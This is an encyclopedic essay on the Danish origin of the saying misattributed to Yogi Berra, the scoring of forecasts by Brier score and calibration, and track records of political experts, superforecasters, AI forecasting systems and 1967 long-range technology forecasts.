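# Yogi Berra's maxim on prediction and the record of expert forecasts on technology and AI

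## Where the saying comes from, and how a forecast is scored

"It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future" is a Danish joke that English speakers usually credit to Yogi Berra (1925–2015), the American baseball catcher, manager and coach. It was in print when Berra was a young player. Economists, engineers and statisticians have quoted it for about seventy years, often as an apology before making a prediction. Researchers have tested the idea behind it by compiling track records, which compare all of a forecaster's predictions, including the misses, with what happened. Track records now exist for political experts, for engineers who wrote about the year 2000, and for the researchers and company leaders who predicted the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). These records matter more now because governments and firms are making plans based on AI forecasts whose dates have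 not yet come.

### A howler from the Danish parliament

The oldest known printed version is in the memoirs of Karl Kristian Steincke, a Social Democrat who was Denmark's justice minister in the later 1930s. Steincke dated the remark to the parliamentary year 1937–38 but did not name the speaker. He included it under a heading that translates as "And finally a couple of parliamentary howlers". The Danish is "Det er vanskeligt at spaa, især naar det gælder Fremtiden", which means "It is difficult to prophesy, especially when it concerns the future". Quote Investigator confirmed the wording from scans of page 227 (*Foresee Is a Great Art Especially if It Concerns the Futire*, 2022).

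Sources cite the book under different titles. It was published in Copenhagen in 1948 as *Farvel og tak*, the fourth volume of a series called *Ogsaa en Tilværelse* (roughly "A Life, Too"), and covers 1935 to 1939. Today in Science History's *Niels Bohr Quotes* gives the same Danish title, volume and page. The *Yale Book of Quotations* lists the book as *Goodbye and Thanks*, a translation of the Danish title, and Hobbs (2007) follows Yale in *Attribution for Prediction difficult quotation*. O'Toole (2011), in *Quote*, looked for an English book of that name and found none.

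Whether the speaker meant to be funny is less clear. Hilden (2008), in *Niels Bohr wasn't the first*, a letter to the *BMJ* from a Copenhagen biostatistician, called the line a slip of the tongue, not a joke, which fits Steincke's heading. The editors of the Danish quotation dictionary *Bevingede ord* were more cautious. They wrote in their 1979 entry, relayed by Zimmer (2005) in *Prediction is difficult, especially about the future*, that the phrase "possibly" arose in parliament. A public appeal failed to identify the speaker, and Steincke, when asked, could not remember who it was. The parliamentary origin therefore rests on one politician's recollection, about ten years after the event.

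A supposed Danish source from 1918 does not show that the joke is older. O'Toole and another quotation researcher, Douglas Wilson, worked out that it lacks the word "especially", which the joke depends on. In 1897, and no doubt long before, Danes were remarking that the future is hard to predict.

The earliest English version that O'Toole found dates from 1956, when Bradford Hill told a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society that prophecy was dangerous, particularly about the future, and credited a Danish proverb. The version with the word "prediction" came from a 1961 article on the Canadian economy. Danes had mostly attributed the saying to the cartoonist Robert Storm Petersen, known as Storm P., though the editors of *Bevingede ord* were certain that he was not its author. The physicist Niels Bohr was credited with it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1971, nine years after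 his death. Bohr probably did say it. According to a 2007 letter to *The Economist* by Felicity Pors of the Niels Bohr Archive, which Hobbs reproduced, he reportedly used the line to illustrate the difference between Danish and Swedish humour, and he usually credited Storm P. A rival story, that Bohr came up with it while answering a question about quantum physics at a public seminar, seems to rest on only one correspondent's word.

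Popik's *Never make forecasts, especially about the future* lists attributions of the saying to Mark Twain in 1974, the film producer Samuel Goldwyn in 1980, and Berra in *Baseball Digest* in October 1991. Quote Investigator found a slightly earlier attribution to Berra, in a Richmond, Virginia, newspaper's report of a tourism marketer's speech in January 1991. Both attributions to Berra came more than forty years after Steincke's memoir, and neither gives an occasion on which he said it. He may have repeated the joke, since several lines credited to him were old jokes already in circulation. Quote Investigator does accept, on good evidence, that Berra told reporters "I really didn't say everything I said" in 1986.

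### What would test it

The joke is that "about the future" is redundant, since predictions are normally about the future. The words are useful in statistics, though, because statisticians often have a model "predict" past data that they held back from it, and a model that passes this test can still fail on next year's events because the world has changed. The saying also implies that people forecast badly, but this is too vague to test without specifying what their forecasts are compared with. A forecaster may do better than a coin toss and worse than a simple rule such as "next year will be like this year".

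The useful evidence is forecasts that people wrote down before the outcomes, scored by a fixed method and compared with what a simple rule would have predicted on the same questions. If the forecasters cannot beat the rule, the joke holds for that subject and that forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the answer. The result may differ at another horizon, since skill at forecasting next month's election may not carry over to forecasting the machines of 2050.

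### Scoring a probability

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The forecaster states a probability for each event. At the question's resolution, the settling of the question once its outcome is known, the scorer writes down 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, takes the gap between that number and the stated probability, squares it, and averages the squares over all the questions:

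Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability stated for question i, and oᵢ is its outcome. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so anyone comparing scores across studies has to check which version each study uses.

Suppose there are ten questions, and three of the events come true.

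| Forecast | Sum of the squared gaps | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% every time | 3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09 = 2.10 | 0.21 |
| 50% every time | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% every time | 3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% on the three that happen, 10% on the rest | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.01 |

Confidence improves a forecaster's score only if it is placed on the right events. If three of ten events happen, someone who put 90% on three of the others and 10% on the remaining seven scores 0.49, about twice as bad as saying 50% throughout.

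Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so shading a forecast up to sound bold, or down to sound careful, raises the penalty on average. This is also why 10% and 50% tie in the table, since each is 20 percentage points away from 30%.

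### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. The person in the example who says 30% ten times is perfectly calibrated, but is no help to anyone who wants to know which three events to prepare for. That takes discrimination, the separate ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and all of the improvement from 0.21 to 0.01 comes from it.

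In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the Brier score along these lines. When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the score equals the calibration error, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the questions. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Saying 10% every time gives 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25. The forecaster in the last row gets 0.01 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.01.

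That forecaster has a small calibration error because the events at 90% happened every time. This looks like underconfidence, but it means very little on ten questions. If the questions are independent, a perfectly calibrated person who gave those probabilities would see all ten fall on the likelier side about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Judging calibration takes at least dozens of questions, preferably hundreds, and they need to be about different things, because ten questions about one election give closer to one question's worth of evidence. Luck also matters when researchers pick out the best performers, since some of the winners of any single round owe their place to chance. This applies to superforecasters, who are selected for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

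### Dates and quantities

Many predictions about technology name a year or an amount. If the forecast is a single figure, the error is the difference between that figure and the outcome. For quantities that grow exponentially, such as computing power, the ratio is usually more informative. A forecast of 10 against an outcome of 100 is wrong by a factor of ten, and calling it "90 too low" hides that.

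A range is better than a single figure because it shows how sure the forecaster was. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside the 80% ranges someone gives for them. This test alone is easy to cheat, because a range of "between now and the year 3000" will contain almost any outcome, so statisticians also penalize width. One standard penalty for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If a technology arrives in 2026, a range of 2028 to 2038 gets a penalty of 10 for its width and 20 for missing by two years, a total of 30. A range of 2020 to 2050 includes the date but also gets a penalty of 30, because it is 30 years wide.

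AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level, often give several points on a curve, such as a 10% chance by one year, 50% by a later year and 90% by a still later one. Each point is a yes-or-no forecast with its own deadline, so a scorer can apply the Brier formula to it when that year arrives. The continuous ranked probability score does this for every possible deadline and adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes.

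### Baselines and aggregates

Whether a Brier score of 0.21 is good depends on how hard the questions are. If the questions are whether each of ten stable governments will fall next week, someone who knows nothing about politics can answer 1% every time and score 0.0001 if none falls. Forecasters are therefore compared with a baseline forecast, a simple rule they should beat, such as assuming that nothing changes, that the trend continues, or that similar events happen as often as they used to. A common summary is the skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. Against a baseline of always saying 30%, the forecaster in the last row of the table has a skill score of about 0.95, and the one who always says 10% has a skill score of about −0.19.

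The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecaster looks skilled, so it deserves some suspicion. A fair baseline uses only what people could know at the time. "Always say 30%" is fair if the answer to similar earlier questions was yes about 30% of the time, but not if somebody calculated the figure after the results were in. The baseline also has to suit the subject. When a price has halved every two years for decades, beating "nothing changes" takes no insight, so the forecaster should have to beat "the trend continues".

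Another strong comparison is an aggregate forecast, which merges many individual forecasts into one, often by taking the median. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 80%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, while the average of their forecasts, 50%, scores 0.25. An averaged probability never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and the gain grows with the disagreement between forecasters. The median doesn't guarantee this, but a few extreme forecasts move it less. Neither method can correct a mistake that everyone in the group shares, and the best individual may still beat both, though nobody knows beforehand who that will be.

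### Why track records are hard to judge

All of this assumes a clear question and a clear answer, and most predictions outside tournaments have neither. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), opens with some old forecasts for the year 2000. One, from *Time* magazine in 1966, was that only 10% of the population would work. That was wrong under any definition, but whether a closer forecast was right would depend on who counts as the population and whether raising children counts as work. The problem is worse for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, because definitions vary and two people can look at the same machine and disagree about whether it qualifies. Words like "soon" and "likely" also make it easier for forecasters to deny that they were wrong.

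The person who grades a forecast usually knows how things turned out. To that person, a vague phrase that happens to fit the outcome looks like foresight, and a grader who admires the forecaster will find more of these phrases than one who does not. The best protection is to write the grading criteria before the event. When it is too late for that, as with old predictions, the next best thing is to have several people grade the forecasts separately, without knowing who made them, and to publish how often the graders disagreed.

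The predictions people remember are a biased sample of those that were made. The same EUISS opening cites an American engineer who in 1900 expected the letters C, X and Q to drop out of use and all wild animals to disappear by 2000, and a *New York Times* science editor who, fifty years later, expected people to eat sweets made from sawdust. People repeat these predictions because they are funny. They have no reason to reprint a dull prediction that came true, such as that most people would still work for wages. The bias can also favour the forecaster, when admirers remember one great hit and forget the rest. In both cases, nobody can calculate a hit rate without knowing how many predictions the person made. A usable track record requires a complete list of predictions, or a sample drawn without regard to the results.

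Scoring forecasts before their deadlines pass causes a subtler error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2040, and ten have happened by 2026. Those ten questions are settled as "yes", and the other ninety are still open. Anyone who scores only the settled questions will find that every event given a 30% chance happened, and will conclude that the forecaster was far too timid. Predicted dates can mislead too, because someone who said in 2010 that a machine would exist by 2020 may already have been proved wrong, while someone who said 2060 can't be proved too optimistic until then. Scorers can avoid these errors by including only questions whose deadlines have passed, whatever the outcome. For long-range AI forecasts, that leaves mainly the short-term predictions that the same people made along the way.

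## Political experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s the American psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going and what would come next. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that Tetlock's research began with this disagreement, which raised the question of what the experts' expertise consisted of. Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, collected their forecasts until 2003, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

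Most questions had three possible answers: no change, more of something, or less of it. For example, an expert might divide 100% between a country's economy growing faster over the next two years, growing at about the same rate, and growing more slowly. The experts answered questions inside and outside their specialities, for periods of about one to ten years. They gave 82,361 probabilities, or roughly 27,000 forecasts with three probabilities each.

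Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. The crudest was a "dart-throwing chimp" that assigns a probability of one third to each answer. Others predicted no change or assumed that the recent rate of change would continue. He also compared the experts with formal statistical models and with Berkeley undergraduates who had read only a short briefing on each country.

### What the experts' scores were

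Tetlock found that the average expert did about as well as chance, but that this average combined two different groups. One group failed to beat chance and did worse than chance on longer-range questions, while the other beat it by a modest margin. The popular version of the result is that experts did no better than chance. Harford is a little kinder, calling them "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". Random House, the publisher of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* (2015), also puts experts slightly above chance and adds that some had real foresight.

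An expert can know something about a subject and still only tie with the chimp. For a three-way question, the Brier score adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for all three answers, so the chimp, which gives each answer an equal chance, always scores 0.67. Suppose an expert puts 80% on a favourite and 10% on each of the other answers. That scores 0.06 if the favourite comes true and 1.46 if it doesn't, so the favourite has to come true about 57% of the time to match the chimp. An expert whose favourite comes true half the time does much better than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time, but averages 0.76 and loses to the chimp. With probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the same expert would have averaged 0.625 and won.

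Tetlock's experts were overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called nearly certain did not. The choice of questions also made the chimp harder to beat. Tetlock wanted questions that experts would find hard, and he set the boundaries between "more", "same" and "less" so that each would come up about equally often. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the experts would have beaten the chimp by a wide margin on easier questions, such as whether a stable democracy will hold its next election. Even on Tetlock's questions, the experts comfortably beat the undergraduates.

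Tetlock could not find a subject on which the experts clearly beat crude extrapolation from the recent past. Even the best experts could account for only about a fifth of the variation in outcomes, compared with a quarter or slightly more for crude extrapolation and nearly half for the statistical models. Specialists also did hardly any better in their own fields than experts from other fields who kept up with the news. Professional knowledge improved accuracy somewhat, but Tetlock found little further gain beyond the level of a well-informed reader.

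### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock found that experts' accuracy was more closely related to their style of thinking than to their political ideology, years of experience or whether they had a doctorate, none of which mattered much. He used a questionnaire about how they reasoned to place them on a scale named after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs", who know one big thing, explain events with a single theory and are confident about extending it to new cases. "Foxes", who know many things, borrow from several theories, change their minds more readily and doubt that politics is very predictable.

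Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs and somewhat better at discrimination, so their advantage didn't come only from hedging. They were still less accurate than the statistical models. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialities. Tetlock argued that expertise gave them more material to defend the theory they already held. Experts who appeared often in the media were, if anything, less accurate than obscure ones, perhaps because producers like guests with a bold and simple story.

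Later work on other people has found a similar pattern. *Predicting progress* describes a three-year tournament with 520 participants, in which people with more intellectual humility (recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge) more accurately forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. They also updated their forecasts more often and gave better-calibrated ranges. Fluid intelligence and political ideology had little predictive value.

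### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Tetlock's study doesn't discredit experts in every field. James Shanteau, an American psychologist, reviewed research on many professions in *Competence in Experts* (1992) and found that competence depended largely on the task. Astronomers, livestock judges, weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters tended to perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts tended to perform badly. Most people in the first group judge physical things or stable problems, see similar cases repeatedly, and soon learn whether they were right. Those in the second group mostly have to predict human behaviour, and often never learn how their cases turned out.

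In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. Each began with reasons to doubt the other's view, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fireground commanders and nurses whose snap judgements were often excellent. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where luck matters a lot but the odds are stable and a player sees thousands of hands.

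They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel sure in fields where neither condition holds. The conditions may also hold for some tasks in a profession and not for others. In medicine, an anaesthetist learns within minutes whether a patient is responding, while a radiologist may never learn whether a diagnosis was right.

Long-range political forecasting gives experts too few repeated cases and too little feedback to develop reliable intuition. A specialist on the Soviet Union saw it collapse only once, and someone who makes five-year forecasts gets only a handful of rounds of feedback in a career. Technology forecasters need repeated cases and feedback too. An engineer may have excellent intuition about whether a design will work next month but no useful intuition about what the industry will look like in twenty years, because only the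 first question has come up often enough to learn from.

### The Good Judgment Project

Feedback is the easier of the two to supply. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, started a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to forecast world events. Typical questions, according to *Research summary prediction polling*, were whether a given ruler would fall, whether an armed conflict would break out, and where a commodity price would go. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers over the internet. By 2015 the volunteers had made more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions, most of which resolved within a year.

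As part of the project, Mellers and her colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams. The training took about an hour and included advice to start from how often similar events have happened before, average several estimates, and avoid common biases. It improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. In the first year, teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone.

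The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain because volunteers chose which questions to answer and when. Someone who answers easy questions late will score well without any special skill. In 2024 Hauenstein and colleagues argued that uncontrolled differences like these can affect the conclusions about teams and training. The findings also conflict with *Predicting progress*, whose participants gained nothing from seeing other people's predictions, possibly because seeing a list of numbers is less useful than arguing about them with teammates.

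At the end of the first year the researchers picked the top 2%, about 60 people, called them superforecasters and put them into teams of about a dozen. In the second year the superforecasters increased their lead over the other volunteers, whereas they would have slipped back towards the average if they had only been lucky. In a typical year about 70% of them kept their place in the top group. These results are good evidence of lasting skill, but they don't show how much of the second-year improvement came from the elite teams, because the researchers didn't assign people to those teams at random.

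Aggregation produced another large gain. The project's algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* gives two examples, in which an average of 80% becomes 95% and 30% becomes 15%. Squaring the odds has nearly this effect, since it turns 4 to 1 (80%) into 16 to 1 (94%). The adjustment makes sense when each person holds a different piece of the evidence. If several people independently lean towards "yes" for different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons would be surer than any of them. If they all got their information from the same newspaper, the adjustment would only make the group overconfident.

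IARPA asked each team to beat the plain average of a control group's forecasts by 20% in the first year and 50% by the fourth. The Good Judgment Project beat it by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Arc Digital reports that the project outperformed those teams by a third or more. Later analysis, summarized in GESDA's *Superforecasting and prediction markets*, attributed the largest share of the gains to lower noise and smaller shares to better information and less bias.

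The project also ran prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared the markets with people's stated probabilities on 261 questions, with more than 2,400 randomly assigned participants. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities, but less accurate than the average after the researchers weighted and adjusted the probabilities as described above.

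According to a famous claim, the project's forecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and found it weak. The comparison was between the project's best aggregate forecast and prices on the analysts' internal prediction market, so the method of aggregation could explain some or all of the difference. For the same reason, the project doesn't show that domain experts are useless. Its volunteers also read experts' work before making their forecasts.

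### How accuracy falls with time

Even a perfect forecaster scores worse over longer periods. Suppose a country's borders have a 2% chance of changing each year. The table gives the best possible forecast of whether they will change at least once, and its average Brier score.

| Forecast horizon | Chance of a change | Best average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 0.02 |
| 5 years | 10% | 0.09 |
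| 10 years | 18% | 0.15 |
| 25 years | 40% | 0.24 |

At a horizon of 25 years, the perfect forecast scores hardly better than a coin toss. A worse score at a longer horizon may therefore only mean that the question is harder, so forecasters should be judged by whether they keep their advantage over a simple rule.

In *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' accuracy approached chance when they forecast about five years ahead. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead, so skill can extend the range of accurate forecasts by some months. The project asked almost no questions about events decades away, so its results don't establish whether skill helps at that range. Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* that they knew of no evidence that anyone could predict anything beyond the obvious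 about politics or economics ten years ahead.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues scored predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Such changes are slow and rare, which makes them easier to forecast than elections or wars.

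Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. On topics where specialists had shown no advantage at short range, accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened. This suggests testing whether a forecaster's expertise helps on short-range questions before relying on it for long-range claims about the same subject. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to help with 25-year forecasts.

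But the result depends on very few events. The researchers recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently, and found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022 and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war by then.

In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for more evidence in collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead whose accuracy someone had checked. Most were hard to use because the forecasts were often vague, rarely came with probabilities and seldom had a baseline, and it was unclear how hard the forecasters had tried. He concluded that we can learn little from past exercises about whether careful long-range forecasting can work. I think that fits the evidence better than the stronger claim that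 nobody can see ten years ahead.

### A million questions on forecasting platforms

There is now far more data on forecasts over shorter horizons. In October 2026 Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and three colleagues at Tel Aviv University published an analysis of 1,014,122 forecasts in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The forecasts came from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and from Metaculus, a site that aggregates people's stated probabilities. They covered ten years, twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Overall the probabilities were "highly calibrated", according to the abstract, which Tabarrok quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026).

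According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms' forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy rose as the event approached, mainly because participants got better at telling what would happen from what wouldn't. But the probabilities were consistently too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections.

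Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, correctly objects that a well-calibrated market can still provide no useful information. But these platforms' forecasts got better at separating what would happen from what would not as the date approached, which shows that they were more than a repeated average.

The large sample is also weaker evidence than it looks, since many contracts can depend on one election or one war. The researchers could use only resolved questions from a single decade, so their results can't settle how well crowds forecast 20 years ahead. An early version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract claims only that the forecasts contain meaningful information about uncertainty.

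Someone can still beat a well-calibrated market. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, compared its forecasts for 16 US Senate races with Polymarket's prices on the day before the November 2026 election. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call. The superforecasters had been more confident than Polymarket that Democrats would win in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan. All four Democrats won, though one national swing could have produced all four results.

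### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete on the same kinds of question. Karger, Bastani and colleagues, including Tetlock, introduced ForecastBench, a benchmark for testing AI systems that keeps adding questions whose answers nobody yet knows. A program generates some of these, called "dataset questions", from records such as share prices and conflict counts. The others, called "market questions", come from forecasting platforms.

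In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that AI systems were near parity with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first among the machines. That system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. A test found no statistically significant difference between Cassi and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

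Harford gives the scores a few months later as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. On this index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a typical gap of 31.1 percentage points between forecast and outcome, or a Brier score of about 0.10.

The human side of this comparison is weak. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones, so the institute must statistically adjust for difficulty. It says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest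 in the answer, but the Good Judgment Project's results for teams support its point. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also relays a superforecaster's warning that when many systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually come out ahead by chance.

Another problem is that a system can look like a good forecaster by repeating a good market price, which adds nothing to what the market already provides. Systems can see the market's price when they answer a market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries scored worse than they would have by repeating the price, and that none demonstrably did better.

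Metaculus compares humans and AI more directly by having a team of its best human forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the top ten AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the Pros, where zero is a tie.

| Round | Bot team relative to Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
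| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove they are equal, since variation between questions could hide a real difference. Individual Pros still took the top four places, and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

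de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a plausible reason for the improvement. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks that hard-to-explain judgement matters less than he had supposed, and that people often use it because a full analysis would take too long. An AI agent can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, including looking up how often similar events have happened. This fits Tetlock's original finding that simple rules based on past cases were hard for experts to beat.

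These results cover a narrow range of questions. Metaculus reports that all the questions in its spring round resolved within months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists some types of question on which AI systems are weaker or untested. One is the conditional question, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a given party won an election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Causal questions are harder still, since a party may win because of a bad economy that would have continued whoever won. Researchers are testing causal questions in a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

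Both human and AI forecasters also struggle to predict progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, Alexander writes, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. AI forecasters remain untested on long-range questions, and researchers can't test a model on old questions instead of waiting for new outcomes, because its training data may contain the answers.

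## "The Year 2000" and other long-range technology forecasts

Engineers and professional futurists have made hundreds of predictions about the world decades ahead, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. The best-known collection is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute, a think tank. He and Wiener listed 100 "technical innovations very likely in the last third of the twentieth century" and another 25 they considered less likely.

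### Grading Kahn and Wiener

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half of the 100 innovations had arrived by the end of the century. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts with backgrounds in industry and universities separately graded the items on a five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 ("Okay") a good one that had come true, a 3 ("Not Yet") something that might still happen, a 4 ("Oops") a plain error, and a 5 ("What?") an error that left the judge wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the items met that standard.

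"Pervasive business use of computers" and "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" were among the best-rated items. Human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. The judges agreed least about vague items such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which an exercise video arguably satisfies. Under the averaging rule, such an item can fail even when most of the panel thinks it happened. For example, if five judges answer "Okay" and three answer "Not Yet", the average is 2.375 and the item fails.

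Albright also sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He argues that the technologies behind computers and communication were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could do well by assuming that this would continue. That assumption held for another 33 years. Albright's recommendation to look for such trends today is sensible, but he identified this one after it had lasted, and another long-running trend in 1967, the increase in airliner speeds, did not continue.

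Muehlhauser thinks it is hard to tell whether 45% is good. Many of the 100 items are ambiguous, and there is no baseline because nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely they thought the same innovations were. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser finds hundreds of statements in their book that read most naturally as predictions.

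Muehlhauser is surer that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that some experts thought each innovation very likely by 2000, and that they themselves probably agreed about 90% to 95% of the list. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading, in which they gave each item a chance of perhaps 65% to 90%, but rejected it because of their second list. They described the 25 innovations on that list as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which covers probabilities from about 17% to 83%. The 100 likelier ones should then be above 83%. Someone who gives 83% to each of 100 events, of which 45 happen, has a Brier score of about 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. For comparison, a review of early calibration studies found that untrained people who felt 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions were right 70% to 80% of the time.

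### Three larger studies

The consultancy Bryce Space and Technology has carried out two larger studies. In 2011, under an earlier name, it analysed 300 technology forecasts on behalf of the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reports the results. The second study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), checked forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead for Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser worked.

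Both studies count a forecast as a hit if the event happens no more than 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 is a hit if the event happens between 1997 and 2003.

Fye and colleagues found that only the forecast horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the success rates as 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but forecasts that came from asking experts had the highest number of events that happened at all, even if earlier or later than forecast. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. But the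 forecasts came from existing documents, so the experts and the quantitative forecasters weren't answering the same questions, and the experts may simply have chosen safer events.

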